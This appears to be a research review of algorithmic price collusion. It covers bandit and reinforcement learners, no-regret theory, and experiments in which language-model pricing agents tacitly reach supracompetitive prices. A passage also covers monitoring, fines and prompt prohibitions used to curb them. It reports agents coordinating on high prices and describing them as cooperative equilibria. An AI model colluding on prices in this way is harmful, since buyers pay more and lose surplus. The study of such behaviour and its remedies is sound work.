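| Learner | Learns from | How it chooses a price |
|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | its own profit | exponential weights on estimated total profits, plus random exploration |
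| BM-RM | its own profit | combines 21 learners like Exp3, one for each price |
| UCB | its own profit | highest average profit plus a bonus for rarely tried prices |
| PPO | its own profit, with the rival's price as an input | policy gradient |
| FTRL | what every price would have earned | follow-the-regularised-leader |
| Full-information regret matching | what every price would have earned | favours prices that would have done better |
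| Weighted fictitious play | what every price would have earned | best response to the rival's recent prices |

Bichler and colleagues ran all 28 pairings, including each learner against itself, for 10 million periods with ten random seeds. They measured average prices over the last 250 periods. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended in the competitive region, as did 5 of the 7 with UCB. The exceptions were:

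| Pairing | Price index | Final price | Combined gain from switching to a best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB and UCB | 0.93 | 0.343 | 217 |
| PPO and weighted fictitious play | 0.46 | 0.219 | 87 |
| PPO and UCB | 0.25 | 0.166 | 47 |

The index is 0 when price equals marginal cost and 1 at the price ceiling, so it is not comparable with Calvano and colleagues' profit gain, which is 0 at the Nash outcome. Total welfare in this market is always 260, and the index also equals the sellers' share of it. When UCB plays against itself, buyers keep about 7 percent of total welfare.

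The last column sums what each seller could gain by switching alone to its best price against the other's final behaviour. At 217, the UCB pair is far from equilibrium. The sellers stay there because UCB has no random exploration, so identical copies with similar experience tend to try the same prices at the same time. Two sellers at 0.360 earn 130 each. If both try 0.347, each earns 123.5, so the lower price looks worse, although a seller who tried it alone would earn 247. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) attributes this explanation to 2021 work on identical deterministic algorithms, which never observe the benefit of undercutting.

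Pairing UCB with a different learner usually breaks this symmetry. In earlier experiments, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner found that prices quickly reached the Nash equilibrium when sellers used different algorithms, and that the UCB effect was much weaker with more than three sellers. These experiments also covered linear and logit demand. Q-learning was the other method that kept prices high when all sellers used it, but the 2026 round robin did not include it.

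Bichler and colleagues do not explain why PPO and weighted fictitious play kept prices high. PPO maximises cumulative profit, and fictitious play responds predictably to recent prices, so PPO may have learned to charge more in some periods so that its rival would raise its prices too.

Even the competitive pairings can take years to settle. Two learners that could evaluate every price settled within 10,000 periods, or about ten weeks if prices change every ten minutes. Pairings with one such learner took a median of 50,000 periods, or almost a year. Pairings with none took a median of 640,000 periods, or 12 years, and two BM-RM sellers took about 4 million, or 76 years. Buyers could pay high prices for most of that time, even though the algorithms eventually compete.

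### Why the type of regret matters

The no-regret learners in earlier sections have no external regret, meaning that in the long run they do at least as well as the best fixed action. Swap regret is a stricter test. For each action, it measures how much better the learner would have done by switching to another action in all the periods when it chose that one. A seller can have no external regret but still have a lot of swap regret.

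Suppose two sellers have no costs and buyers will pay up to 1 for a single unit. The sellers always charge the same price, which varies from period to period between 0.37 and 1. The chance that it is at least p is 1/(e·p), where e is about 2.72. The average price is then 0.74, and each seller earns half of that, 0.37. A seller that instead charged slightly less than p in every period would win the sale whenever the common price was at least p. It would earn about

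p × 1/(e·p) = 1/e ≈ 0.37,

so no fixed price does better, and neither seller has external regret.

But the common price is exactly 1 in 37 percent of periods, and each seller then earns 0.50. A seller that charged 0.99 instead of 1 in only those periods would earn 0.99 in each. Charging 0.99 in every period doesn't capture this gain, because the seller loses every sale when the common price is lower.

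Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* that for any demand that doesn't increase with price, some pair of no-external-regret learners can sustain high prices. They also prove that two no-swap-regret learners with equal costs always drive prices down to about cost. In outline, the argument starts with the highest price at which both sellers keep making sales. They sell at that price only when they tie, and if it is more than two steps above cost, a seller would earn more by swapping it for the price just below. Sales at that price therefore die out, and the same argument then applies to the next price down. In Bichler and colleagues' market, the result limits each seller's long-run profit to 13, which is 5 percent of the monopoly profit.

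One seller with no swap regret isn't always enough to bring prices down. Maiti and colleagues construct a pair of sellers that sustains high prices, even though one has no swap regret and the other has only no external regret. With three or more sellers, two no-swap-regret learners are enough to bring prices down, whatever the others do. The most that no-external-regret sellers can earn also falls exponentially as their number grows, and in the researchers' calculations it was negligible with more than five sellers.

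Maiti and colleagues show that learners with no external regret could reach high prices, but not that any particular algorithm will. Exp3 has no external regret, yet it reached the competitive region in every pairing of the round robin. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner attribute this to Exp3 being mean-based, which means that it almost never plays an action whose average payoff so far is clearly below another's. They prove that mean-based learners converge to Nash prices or adjacent ones in the standard pricing games they study. Roughly, sellers abandon the highest price first because undercutting it earns more on average, then the next highest, and so on. Each step happens only after the sellers' average payoffs reflect the previous one, which may help explain why convergence is slow.

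### Sellers who ignore their rivals' prices

Many pricing programs estimate how sales depend on their own price and leave out everyone else's. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, call such sellers oblivious, and sellers who include rivals' prices informed. In their two-seller example, seller i sells

2.5 − pᵢ + 0.4·pⱼ

units, plus random noise, and has no costs. Its best price against a rival's price pⱼ is (2.5 + 0.4·pⱼ)/2. When both sellers charge their best price, that price is 2.5/1.6 = 1.56, and each earns 2.44. If they maximise their joint revenue, they charge 2.5/1.2 = 2.08 and earn 2.60 each, while sales fall from 1.56 to 1.25 units per seller.

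An oblivious seller fits a straight line to its own past prices and sales, charges the price that the line implies is best, and adds a small random change to keep learning. If its rival's prices have tended to rise and fall with its own, it underestimates how many buyers it loses by charging more, because the rival's increases sent some of them back. On average, its estimated slope is −1 + 0.4r, where r measures how much the rival's price has moved for each unit of its own. If r is the same for both sellers, they come to rest at a price of

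2.5/(1.6 − 0.4r).

| r | Estimated slope | Resting price | Revenue per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.2 | 1.39 | 2.31 |
| 0 | −1.0 | 1.56 | 2.44 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | 1.79 | 2.55 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 2.08 | 2.60 |

Sellers whose prices have moved in perfect step therefore settle at the price that maximizes their joint revenue, each believing it is a monopolist facing a demand slope of −0.6. Sellers settle below the competitive price if their prices have tended to move in opposite directions.

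If the random changes fade, r depends on chance events early in play. Wu and Zeevi prove that each seller's average price still converges under broad conditions, but the limit depends on the history of play. Among their simulated runs with the same settings, one ended near the competitive price, another near the joint-revenue price and a third in between. Most runs ended above the competitive price when both sellers reduced exploration at the same rate, but prices clustered around the competitive level when one seller explored much more than the other.

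In the unequal case, the seller that explores more learns to respond correctly to its rival, while the other generally keeps earning less revenue than its best response would bring. Wu and Zeevi argue that each seller therefore has a reason to explore more than its rival, until both explore permanently. Their independent random changes then outweigh any common movement, r approaches zero, and the underlying prices converge to 1.56. The proof requires exploration to be strong compared with the sellers' influence on each other, but prices still converged in simulations that fell short of this condition by a factor of 10 to 100.

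Permanent exploration costs each seller revenue equal to the variance of its random price changes in every period, which is about 2 percent of competitive revenue when the variance is 0.05. Informed sellers avoid this cost because they learn the true demand and can let exploration fade. Their prices also converge to 1.56. Wu and Zeevi conclude that sellers should account for rivals' prices, and that ignoring them is not a reliable way to raise prices.

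That conclusion assumes that oblivious sellers keep exploring. Two sellers who gradually explore less, at the same rate, would often earn more than the competitive revenue. Wu and Zeevi consider such symmetry unlikely without explicit coordination, but two sellers could end up with it without contact if they bought the same program and kept its default settings.

### Comparison with smoothed best response

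FTRL and Exp3 are close to smoothed best response, which compares all actions against what rivals are doing now. But neither method discounts older payoffs, so the theory of regularised learners applies instead. In almost all games, only strict equilibria are attracting for these learners.

Bichler and colleagues' market is one of the exceptions. Only 0.113 is a strict equilibrium price there, because when both sellers charge 0.126, each earns 13 whether it stays or undercuts to 0.113. Yet two Exp3 sellers settled at 0.126. Exploration can explain this, because a rival that occasionally tries other prices makes 0.126 more profitable than 0.113. When the rival tries one of the 18 higher prices, a seller earns 26 at 0.126 but only 13 at 0.113. Charging 0.126 is worse than charging 0.113 only when the rival tries 0.113.

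The sellers are locked into a pure equilibrium that is inefficient for them, as the theory predicts. Each earns 13, although both could earn 130 at the price ceiling. Buyers keep 90 percent of the total surplus. Weighted fictitious play and Wu and Zeevi's informed sellers also closely resemble smoothed best response. They respond to an average of the rival's past prices, but without deliberate smoothing. They also reach competitive prices, except when fictitious play competes against PPO.

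So and Ma's efficiency theorem concerns mixed equilibria, but these learners settle at pure ones, so the simulations don't test it. A market like Varian's model of sales would be a better test.

Most of the high prices come from learners that compare their options differently from smoothed best response. Q-learners compare estimates made at different times. Identical UCB sellers observe only what happens when both change their prices together, and oblivious sellers attribute the effects of a rival's price changes to their own.

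## Simulated markets with language-model agents

Conventional pricing algorithms start with no information about markets and may need hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. Large language models have already been trained on text about competition and price wars, so pricing agents built on them can settle within tens or hundreds of periods. Where they settle depends on details that the theorems leave out, such as the wording of their instructions.

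### Learning with fixed weights

The learners in earlier sections adapt by changing numbers, such as the probabilities of their actions or the weights of a network. In these experiments, the language model's weights stay fixed during play, and it adapts only through changes in the text it receives. Each period, a program typically sends the model its instructions, a record of past prices and profits, and the model's notes from the previous period. The model replies with a price and new notes.

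Unlike a smoothed best responder, a language model has no fixed rule that ties its price to its profit. It may react sensibly to a loss, or it may keep an unprofitable price because its notes describe that price as stable. The theorems of So and Ma therefore do not cover these agents.

The agents are not always strictly independent either. They don't see their rivals' profits, but Lee's prompt gives a single marginal cost for a market of four firms, so an agent can estimate its rivals' margins. Two sellers may also use the same model. They may then respond alike to the same history, as identical UCB sellers do, even though neither seller's profit changes the other's weights.

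### The wording of the prompt

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents in Calvano and colleagues' logit market, where the Nash price is 1.47 and the joint-monopoly price is 1.93. The agents saw both sellers' past prices and their own sales, but not the demand formula. They could not communicate, and the researchers did not tell them that their rival was a program.

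*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeats Fish and colleagues' experiment with a cheaper model and describes the original design. Fish and colleagues first tested several models as monopolists and chose GPT-4. They then compared two prompts, running each 21 times for 300 periods. In both, they told the agent to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. In the first, they added that it should not take actions that "undermine profitability". In the second, they allowed risky or aggressive exploration and noted that a seller usually sells more by charging less than its competitor.

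Prices rose above the Nash level under both prompts. They were higher under the first, where the two sellers together earned nearly the joint-monopoly profit. In some runs the sellers charged more than the monopoly price. Fish and colleagues report in the August 2026 version of their paper that their main findings also hold for GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, and for markets with noise, unequal demand or different pricing algorithms.

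They also tested whether the agents' notes affect prices by rewinding finished runs and replacing an agent's notes with notes from other runs. Notes about avoiding a price war made the agent charge substantially more than it had originally, and notes about undercutting led to lower prices. The notes therefore influence the price, but they may not describe everything behind the model's choice. Agents' prices also tended to follow the rival's previous price, which is consistent with reward and punishment, though forced price cuts test this more directly.

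The effect of the wording is easier to reproduce than the high prices. Garra found that with DeepSeek-V3.1, 76 percent of runs with the first prompt ended above the Nash price, but 5 percent ended above the monopoly price. With the second prompt, 29 percent ended above the Nash price, and the average price was below it.

### What the agent sees

Bichler and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash throughout and varied how it received information and set prices. They reused the market from their round robin of conventional learners, in which the cheaper seller makes all the sales and buyers pay up to 0.36. The table compares two kinds of agent, each playing against a copy of itself.

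| | Raw-history agent | Summary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Output | one price | a probability for each of 21 prices |
| Decides | every period | every 25 or 50 periods |
| History | each of the last 100 periods | average sales and profit at each price it has tried |
| Rival's prices | visible | hidden |
| Buyers' share of total surplus | 15% | 95% |

The summary agents that decided every 50 periods had the same profit-oriented prompt as the raw-history agents, so the prompt does not explain the difference.

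To find out which features of the agents matter, the researchers changed them separately in the two-firm logit market. Raw-history agents charged about the monopoly price, even when they had to choose from 21 prices or give probabilities. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history each brought the price about halfway down to the Nash level, and doing both lowered it further. With all the features of the summary agent that decides every 50 periods, the price was 13 percent of the way from Nash to monopoly. The loss of total welfare compared with Nash pricing fell from 12.9 percent to 0.8 percent. These estimates are rough because each version had five runs and results varied widely between them.

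The agents' notes changed in the same way. When agents saw raw histories and rival prices, 96 to 99 percent of their notes discussed the rival, compared with 3 to 6 percent when they saw summaries and rival prices were hidden.

Bichler and colleagues also found a simple formula that imitates the summary agent in the market with identical goods. It gives the price at step k above cost a score of roughly

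v(k) − b · max(k − m, 0),

where v(k) is a running average of profit at that price, m is the step the agent has recently used most, and b is a penalty for going higher. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the formula also adds some exploration just above m. The result is then averaged with the agent's own recent prices. In simulations on data held back from the fitting, its final price differed from the language model's by 0.020 on average, a smaller error than any of the alternatives tested.

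This formula closely resembles So and Ma's smoothed learner, which also mixes its old strategy with a softmax reply. It mainly adds a reluctance to raise the price and a rule that v(k) changes only when the agent charges price k. It does not describe the raw-history agent, which often rejects a profitable price cut because it predicts that its rival will respond.

A seller can gain by switching to a language model even if prices stay low. Over 2,000 periods, summary agents earned 71 to 72 percent of all profit against Exp3, BM-RM, PPO and UCB, mostly by undercutting learners that were still far from settling. Buyers kept 72 to 84 percent of the surplus towards the end. The advantage may disappear against faster learners. In one run, a conventional algorithm that could evaluate every price earned 71 percent of the profit against a raw-history agent by pricing a step or two below it.

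### One agent holds the price up and another undercuts it

Bichler and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of agent. In one run, a raw-history agent faced a summary agent that chose new probabilities every period, and each could see the other's prices. After about 45 periods, both moved to the top of the price range. In the last 100 periods, the raw-history agent always charged 0.36, while the summary agent charged 0.36 two thirds of the time and 0.347 otherwise.

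Whenever the summary agent undercut, it made all the sales. It earned about 169 per period on average, while the raw-history agent earned 87. Together they earned 98 percent of the monopoly profit, so the outcome was almost efficient for the sellers but very unequal. The raw-history agent would have earned about 206 per period if it had always charged 0.347 and its rival had not reacted.

Bichler and colleagues call this pattern anchor-and-harvest. One agent keeps its price high or repeatedly restores it, and another sells just below that price. When the researchers hid the rival's prices from the summary agent, it could no longer undercut by exactly one step, but it could still tell from its own sales that high prices were profitable. The raw-history agent sometimes cut its price to win back buyers and then raised it again. The average market price fell to 0.26, and the summary agent earned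 71 percent of the profit.

A better-informed agent may therefore earn less, but which agent gains is not predictable. In one pairing, both agents chose single prices, but one saw the raw history and the other saw only summaries. When the summary agent could see its rival's prices, it earned 86 percent of the profit. When it couldn't, the raw-history agent earned 75 percent. With GPT-5.6 Terra in place of Gemini, and rival prices visible, the agents split the profit equally without reasoning, but the raw-history agent earned 96 percent with medium reasoning.

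Adding sellers did not always lower prices. Three raw-history agents repeatedly undercut one another and then raised prices again, while four settled at the price ceiling. Three-seller markets that mixed the two kinds of agent ended close to the competitive price. Bichler and colleagues ran each of these mixed and larger markets only once, for 300 periods, so the results don't show how often these outcomes would occur.

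### Four models in one market

Lee also found that the agent that raises the price can earn less than its followers. The experiment used the four-seller logit market introduced earlier and repeated each market 20 times. Lee used each provider's cheapest tier (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash) and turned reasoning off or set it to the lowest level.

All agents had the same instructions, which did not mention rivals' strategies. They saw the last 20 periods and could write a plan and an insight of up to 40 words each. Lee tested 11 compositions: four markets with a single model, six with two sellers on each of two models, and one with all four models. Each run lasted 200 periods, and the results cover the last 50. Lee calls the profit gain the share of the monopoly rent. Total welfare in the table is the sum of Lee's figures for profit and consumer surplus.

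| Market | Profit gain | Price | Total profit | Consumer surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash price | 0% | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.02 | 1.35 |
| Joint monopoly | 100% | 2.05 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 1.16 |
| Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.21 |
| Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 1.30 |
| GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 1.12 |
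| All four | 2% | 1.41 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 1.31 |

The GPT sellers earned less than they would have at the Nash price because they priced too high. In 14 of 20 runs, their prices drifted to between 2.80 and 3.20, far above the monopoly level, and many buyers bought nothing. The sellers' plans contained only a rule to stay close to rivals' prices, with no profit calculations. Total welfare was about 60 percent below the Nash level.

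Prices near 3.00 are inefficient even for the sellers, who would all earn more at a lower common price. Each seller could also gain by cutting only its own price, so these prices are not a Nash equilibrium. Prices also stopped changing at 3.00 in four of the 20 Gemini markets, and the agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

Fish and colleagues' agents earned high profits with GPT-4, so not all GPT models fail as the cheap one did. The average for the DeepSeek markets is misleading because half of them settled near the Nash price and the other half between 1.60 and 2.20.

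Opening prices help explain the results in markets that mix models. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Both adjusted their prices for about 30 periods and then almost stopped. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini agents lowered their price in the next period only 22 percent of the time and Claude agents 18 percent. Gemini's higher opening price tends to leave a market at a higher price. With two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the profit gain was 73 percent, compared with an average of 48 percent for the all-Gemini and all-DeepSeek markets.

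DeepSeek profited most from this. Its sellers charged 1.79 on average, and the Gemini sellers charged 1.85. At those prices, the demand formula gives a profit of 0.197 for each DeepSeek seller and 0.167 for each Gemini seller. In the six two-model pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. In the market with all four models, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

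Two GPT sellers were enough to keep most markets from settling. Among runs that combined two models, 6 of 60 settled when one of the models was GPT, compared with 50 of 60 when neither was.

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The average profit gain was 31 percent in mixed markets and 40 percent in single-model ones, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The largest drop was in the market with all four models, where the gain was 2 percent, compared with the single-model average of 40 percent. After a correction for testing seven mixed markets, this drop is significant in only one of Lee's two tests, and none of the other six markets shows a significant difference in Lee's main test.

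### Do differences between agents lower prices?

Keppo, Li and colleagues seem to disagree with Lee. In a 2026 revision of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2025), they conclude that collusion among language models is fragile when the agents differ. They ran the two-firm logit market ten times for each pairing, for up to 1,000 periods per run, using a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They told patient agents to give each period's profit 95 percent of the weight of the previous period's, and short-sighted agents to consider only current profit.

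| Pair | Average price | Above Nash price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Patient and short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees the rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Language model and Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Language model and Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| 32-billion and 14-billion-parameter models | 1.78 | 21% |

The pairs with a Q-learner never settled, so the table gives the lower of their two final prices.

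The theory of repeated games predicts that sellers can sustain high prices more easily when they are patient and notice each other's price cuts. Suppose two sellers charge 1.80 and earn 0.33 each. A seller could earn at most 0.36 by cutting its price for one period, but would earn only 0.22 per period if both then charged the Nash price forever. The cut is unprofitable overall if the seller values next period's profit at more than about 26 percent of this period's. If its rival notices only half of all price cuts, this threshold rises to about 42 percent. A fully short-sighted seller would always cut its price, so the theory strictly predicts the Nash price whenever one seller is short-sighted, but Keppo and colleagues' agents still charged 10 percent more than that.

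Most of the apparent disagreement with Lee arises because the two experiments vary different things. Lee gave all agents the same goal and information and changed only the model. In the closest comparison in Keppo and colleagues' experiment, differences in model size also had little effect on prices. Their large price reductions came from differences in goals, information or type of algorithm, none of which Lee varied. The low prices in Lee's market with all four models also fit the idea that some differences make collusion fragile.

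The experiments differ on who benefits from leading. In Keppo and colleagues' example run, the leader was the larger model. It kept the price high at first, then undercut the smaller model, charging about 1.75 while the smaller one charged about 1.80.

Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of sellers, all using the same model, and compared every price with the two-seller Nash price of 1.47. The Nash price falls as sellers are added, so this comparison understates how far prices remained above it. The last column instead uses the Nash price for each number of sellers, calculated from the demand formula.

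| Sellers | Price | Above two-seller Nash price | Above actual Nash price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Three sellers charged the joint-monopoly price for a market of three. Four sellers charging 1.63 would have a profit gain of about 57 percent, between the gains in Lee's DeepSeek and Gemini markets. Five sellers never settled, but they still ended well above the competitive price.

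The results with GPT-5-mini show that a fall in price need not mean weaker collusion. Over five runs, two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, well above the monopoly price of 1.93. When one agent was short-sighted, the average fell to 2.00. If both sellers charge the average price, the demand formula gives each a profit of about 0.24 in the first case and 0.33 in the second. Making one agent short-sighted therefore brought the sellers closer to the monopoly profit and also helped buyers.

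### Prohibitions and penalties

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared outside enforcement with a prompt that tells agents not to collude. Two firms choose how much to produce of two goods, and each can make one of the goods more cheaply. The firms might divide the market, with each producing mainly its cheaper good. The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in same-model and mixed pairs, with 90 runs for each of three conditions.

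In the enforcement condition, a separate program monitored production and issued warnings, fines of 35 to 100 percent of a round's profit, and temporary suspensions. The researchers measured collusion by how far firms specialised, and how concentrated production of each good became, compared with the Nash equilibrium. Severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of runs with no intervention, 44 percent with the prohibition and 6 percent with enforcement. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

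In theory, enforcement deters collusion if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from colluding. With costs of 40 and 50 per unit and the demand from the replicated experiment, dividing the market perfectly would raise each firm's profit from about 1,444 to 1,800 per round. A fine of 35 percent of profit would remove this gain if it followed collusion at least 56 percent of the time.

However, specialisation is an imperfect measure of harm to buyers. Without intervention, the two firms together earned an average of 79,829 per run, about what they would have earned in 28 rounds at the Nash quantities. The agents could see up to 30 past rounds, so the runs probably lasted more than 30 rounds. If so, the supposedly colluding firms earned less than they would have at the Nash equilibrium. The enforcement program also checked for the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion.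 The experiment is therefore good evidence that fines change the behaviour they target, but weaker evidence that buyers benefit.

Prohibitions can have very different effects on similar models. In this experiment, GPT-5 Mini colluded more on average with the prohibition than without it. In Keppo and colleagues' pricing market, an instruction to avoid collusion led two patient GPT-5-mini agents to lower their price from 2.31 to 1.04, almost to cost. The difference may be because a seller can obviously comply by cutting its price, while it is less clear how much a firm should produce to comply. At 1.04, each seller would earn about a tenth of its Nash profit, so firms would have little reason to use such a prompt voluntarily.

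Garra compared remedies by the resulting prices in Fish and colleagues' market. The first was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. The second deducted expected damages from each seller's profit, and the damages grew the longer and further the seller charged above the Nash price. The agents saw only the reduced profit and did not know the rule. The table covers the prompt that had led to high prices, with seven runs for each condition.

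| Remedy | Average price | Runs above Nash price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 3 of 7 |

Garra also added a third seller that charged random prices around 1.47. The two language-model agents then charged 1.33 on average, below the new Nash price of 1.38. The damages rule needs no extra seller, but it requires the regulator to know the Nash and monopoly prices. Garra could calculate these from the simulation's known costs and demand, but a regulator of a real market would have to estimate the costs and demand first.

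## Testing whether high prices are enforced

Whether a remedy for high prices works depends on why they are high. Suppose the two sellers in Calvano and colleagues' logit market each charge 2.00, which is twice their cost and slightly above the joint-monopoly price. Each earns 0.33 per period, compared with 0.22 at the Nash price. A seller that cut its price to 1.80 would earn 0.42 until its rival reacted, but neither cuts its price. The table lists four possible reasons.

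| Why neither seller cuts its price | What the rival would do after a cut | What would end the high price |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement: a cut would set off others that make it unprofitable | cut its own price | hiding price cuts from rivals, or fines larger than the gain from high prices |
| Habit: each follows a fixed rule, such as doubling its cost | nothing | a change in the prompt or in costs |
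| Learning error: each underestimates what a cut would earn | nothing, or no more than a competitive firm would | more exploration, or an algorithm that evaluates every price |
| Fear: an earlier rival punished cuts, so neither tries one now | nothing | one seller trying a cut and finding that it pays |

Buyers pay the same in all four cases. But if the sellers don't enforce the price, either could gain by cutting it, so it lasts only until one tries a cut and learns from the result. An enforced price can survive even when sellers optimise well. Calvano and colleagues add that firms would probably soon drop algorithms that badly fail to optimise, which would leave competition authorities little to worry about.

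Prices can be high without enforcement. In 2008, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that Q-learning firms produced less than the Nash quantity, which raised prices. Firms that were short-sighted and had no memory of past play restricted output even more, although they could not punish each other.

### Forcing a price cut

Calvano and colleagues tested for punishment directly. Once their Q-learners had settled on prices, they forced one seller to undercut the other for a single period and then let both continue. The rival lowered its price, and both sellers gradually returned to their earlier prices. The researchers concluded that the sellers had learned to punish price cuts temporarily.

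Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment on 1,024 pairs of Q-learners after switching off their learning. After one seller made the forced price cut, its rival also cut its price in 99 percent of pairs, by 0.30 on average. The first seller gained an average of 0.035 in the period of the forced cut but lost an average of 0.208 afterwards, and the cut was unprofitable overall in 92 percent of pairs.

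However, the rival also cut its price in 94 percent of pairs when the researchers forced a seller to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) reports the same reaction. A rule of punishing every departure from the usual price could explain this reaction, but so could two strategies that together lead back to the same prices from any starting prices. In 89 percent of pairs, all 225 combinations of last period's prices led to the same stable pair of prices or the same cycle. Even sellers with random Q-tables returned to their earlier prices in 70 percent of trials, so the return to high prices is weak evidence of punishment.

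A seller can also cheat more profitably with a series of price changes than with a single cut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most profitable plan against each rival's fixed strategy, letting the seller choose a new price every period. These plans raised discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. In theory, if no single price change is profitable in any situation, no series of changes is profitable either. But the forced cut tests only the prices on which the sellers have settled. When the researchers trained five pairs of sellers until their strategies stopped changing, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the best plan still raised discounted profit by 10.4 percent. They conclude that prices stay high because the sellers never try the profitable plans once exploration has ended.

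They also paired sellers from different training runs. Prices had been 67 percent of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price, and they fell to 13 percent. Calvano and colleagues had tried the same thing but let the sellers keep learning, and profits partly recovered after tens of thousands of periods. Replacing one seller's algorithm could therefore lower prices, but perhaps only for some months if sellers change prices every ten minutes.

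Neural networks can learn to punish price cuts too. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) trained sellers with soft actor-critic, which rewards randomness as well as profit. The sellers could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods. In 36 percent of simulations, the rival's punishment made one-period price cuts unprofitable. Plans covering more periods might still be profitable, as they were against the Q-learners.

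### Comparing two copies of a market

A language model can reply differently to the same prompt, so a change in its price after a forced cut may be due to chance. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, therefore compare two copies of the same market:

1. They run the market for a while and save its state, including the history and notes that each agent sees.
2. In one copy, they replace one agent's price with a price 10 percent lower for a single period. They leave the other copy alone.
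3. They continue both copies for several periods with the same random draws, so the agents should give the same replies until the cut changes what they see.
4. They measure how much lower the rival's price is in the copy with the cut, and divide this by the size of the cut. A response of 1 is a full match.
5. They compare the response with that of a firm that maximises only its current profit.
6. They calculate whether the cut raised the discounted profit of the agent that made it.

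A firm that maximises only current profit also lowers its price when a rival does, so a price cut is evidence of enforcement only if it is larger than the cut such a firm would make. In the logit market, that firm's best price is 1.687 when its rival charges 2.00 and 1.614 when its rival charges 1.80. It would therefore answer a cut of 0.20 with a cut of about 0.073, or 37% of the rival's cut.

Tran and Yu first checked the method by running pairs of copies without any price cut. The copies gave identical replies in 94 to 98 percent of calls when the researchers ran the model themselves, but in only 23 to 45 percent through OpenAI's interface. This lower match rate makes the results for OpenAI's models noisier but does not bias them.

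They also tested placebo agents, which consider only current profit and so have no reason to punish. In another check, they multiplied all costs and prices by ten, which raises the Nash and monopoly prices tenfold and leaves any equilibrium at the same relative position between them. If an agent's price changes its relative position, the agent is following a rule tied to particular numbers.

Finally, Tran and Yu tested agents that were likely to punish. Language models instructed to punish price cuts answered a cut with one 1.72 times as large, and Q-learners answered with one 1.3 times as large. Both responses made the original cut unprofitable. The Q-learners also answered a forced price rise with a cut 1.26 times as large as the rise. Tran and Yu still classify the Q-learners as punishers, because their test counts any sufficiently strong response that makes a cut unprofitable, regardless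 of the rule that produces it. Under Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's stricter standard, such a response isn't enough if a longer plan of deviation would be profitable.

### What a small language model learns from its rivals

Tran and Yu used GRPO to train Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million parameters, to set prices. They credited each price with the profit from that period plus the profits from later periods, discounted by 10 percent per period. Before training, the model charged several times its cost and earned 13 percent of the Nash profit.

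The researchers trained the model against a copy of itself, a tit-for-tat rival that copied the model's last price, or a rival that cheated. They then paired each trained model with its own copy and forced a 10 percent price cut. The table shows the first run of each kind, with the gain from the cut measured in periods of Nash profit.

| Trained against | Usual price | Profit compared with Nash | Response to the cut | Gain from the cut |
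|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | 1.50 | 1.05 times | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1.50 times | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| A cheating rival | 2.00 | 1.49 times | 1.00 | −0.18 |

The model learned, against a copy of itself, to charge its cost plus 0.50 whatever the other seller did. In the original market, this was close to the competitive (Nash) markup of 0.47. When Tran and Yu multiplied costs and prices by ten, the model still added 0.50, although the Nash markup rose to 4.73, and profits fell to 11 percent of the Nash level. Cutting the price from 1.50 in the original market loses money even though the rival doesn't react, because 1.50 is already close to the Nash price. Showing that a price cut is unprofitable is therefore not enough to show that sellers enforce high prices.

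Against tit-for-tat, a price cut wins extra buyers for only one period before the rival matches it, so the model learned to keep its price at the monopoly level. But tit-for-tat never cuts first, so the model never learned how to respond to a cut. In all three runs, when two copies of the model played each other, neither punished price cuts, so either could have gained by cutting its price. A larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, also kept prices high against tit-for-tat, but two copies of it gradually undercut each other to well below the Nash price.

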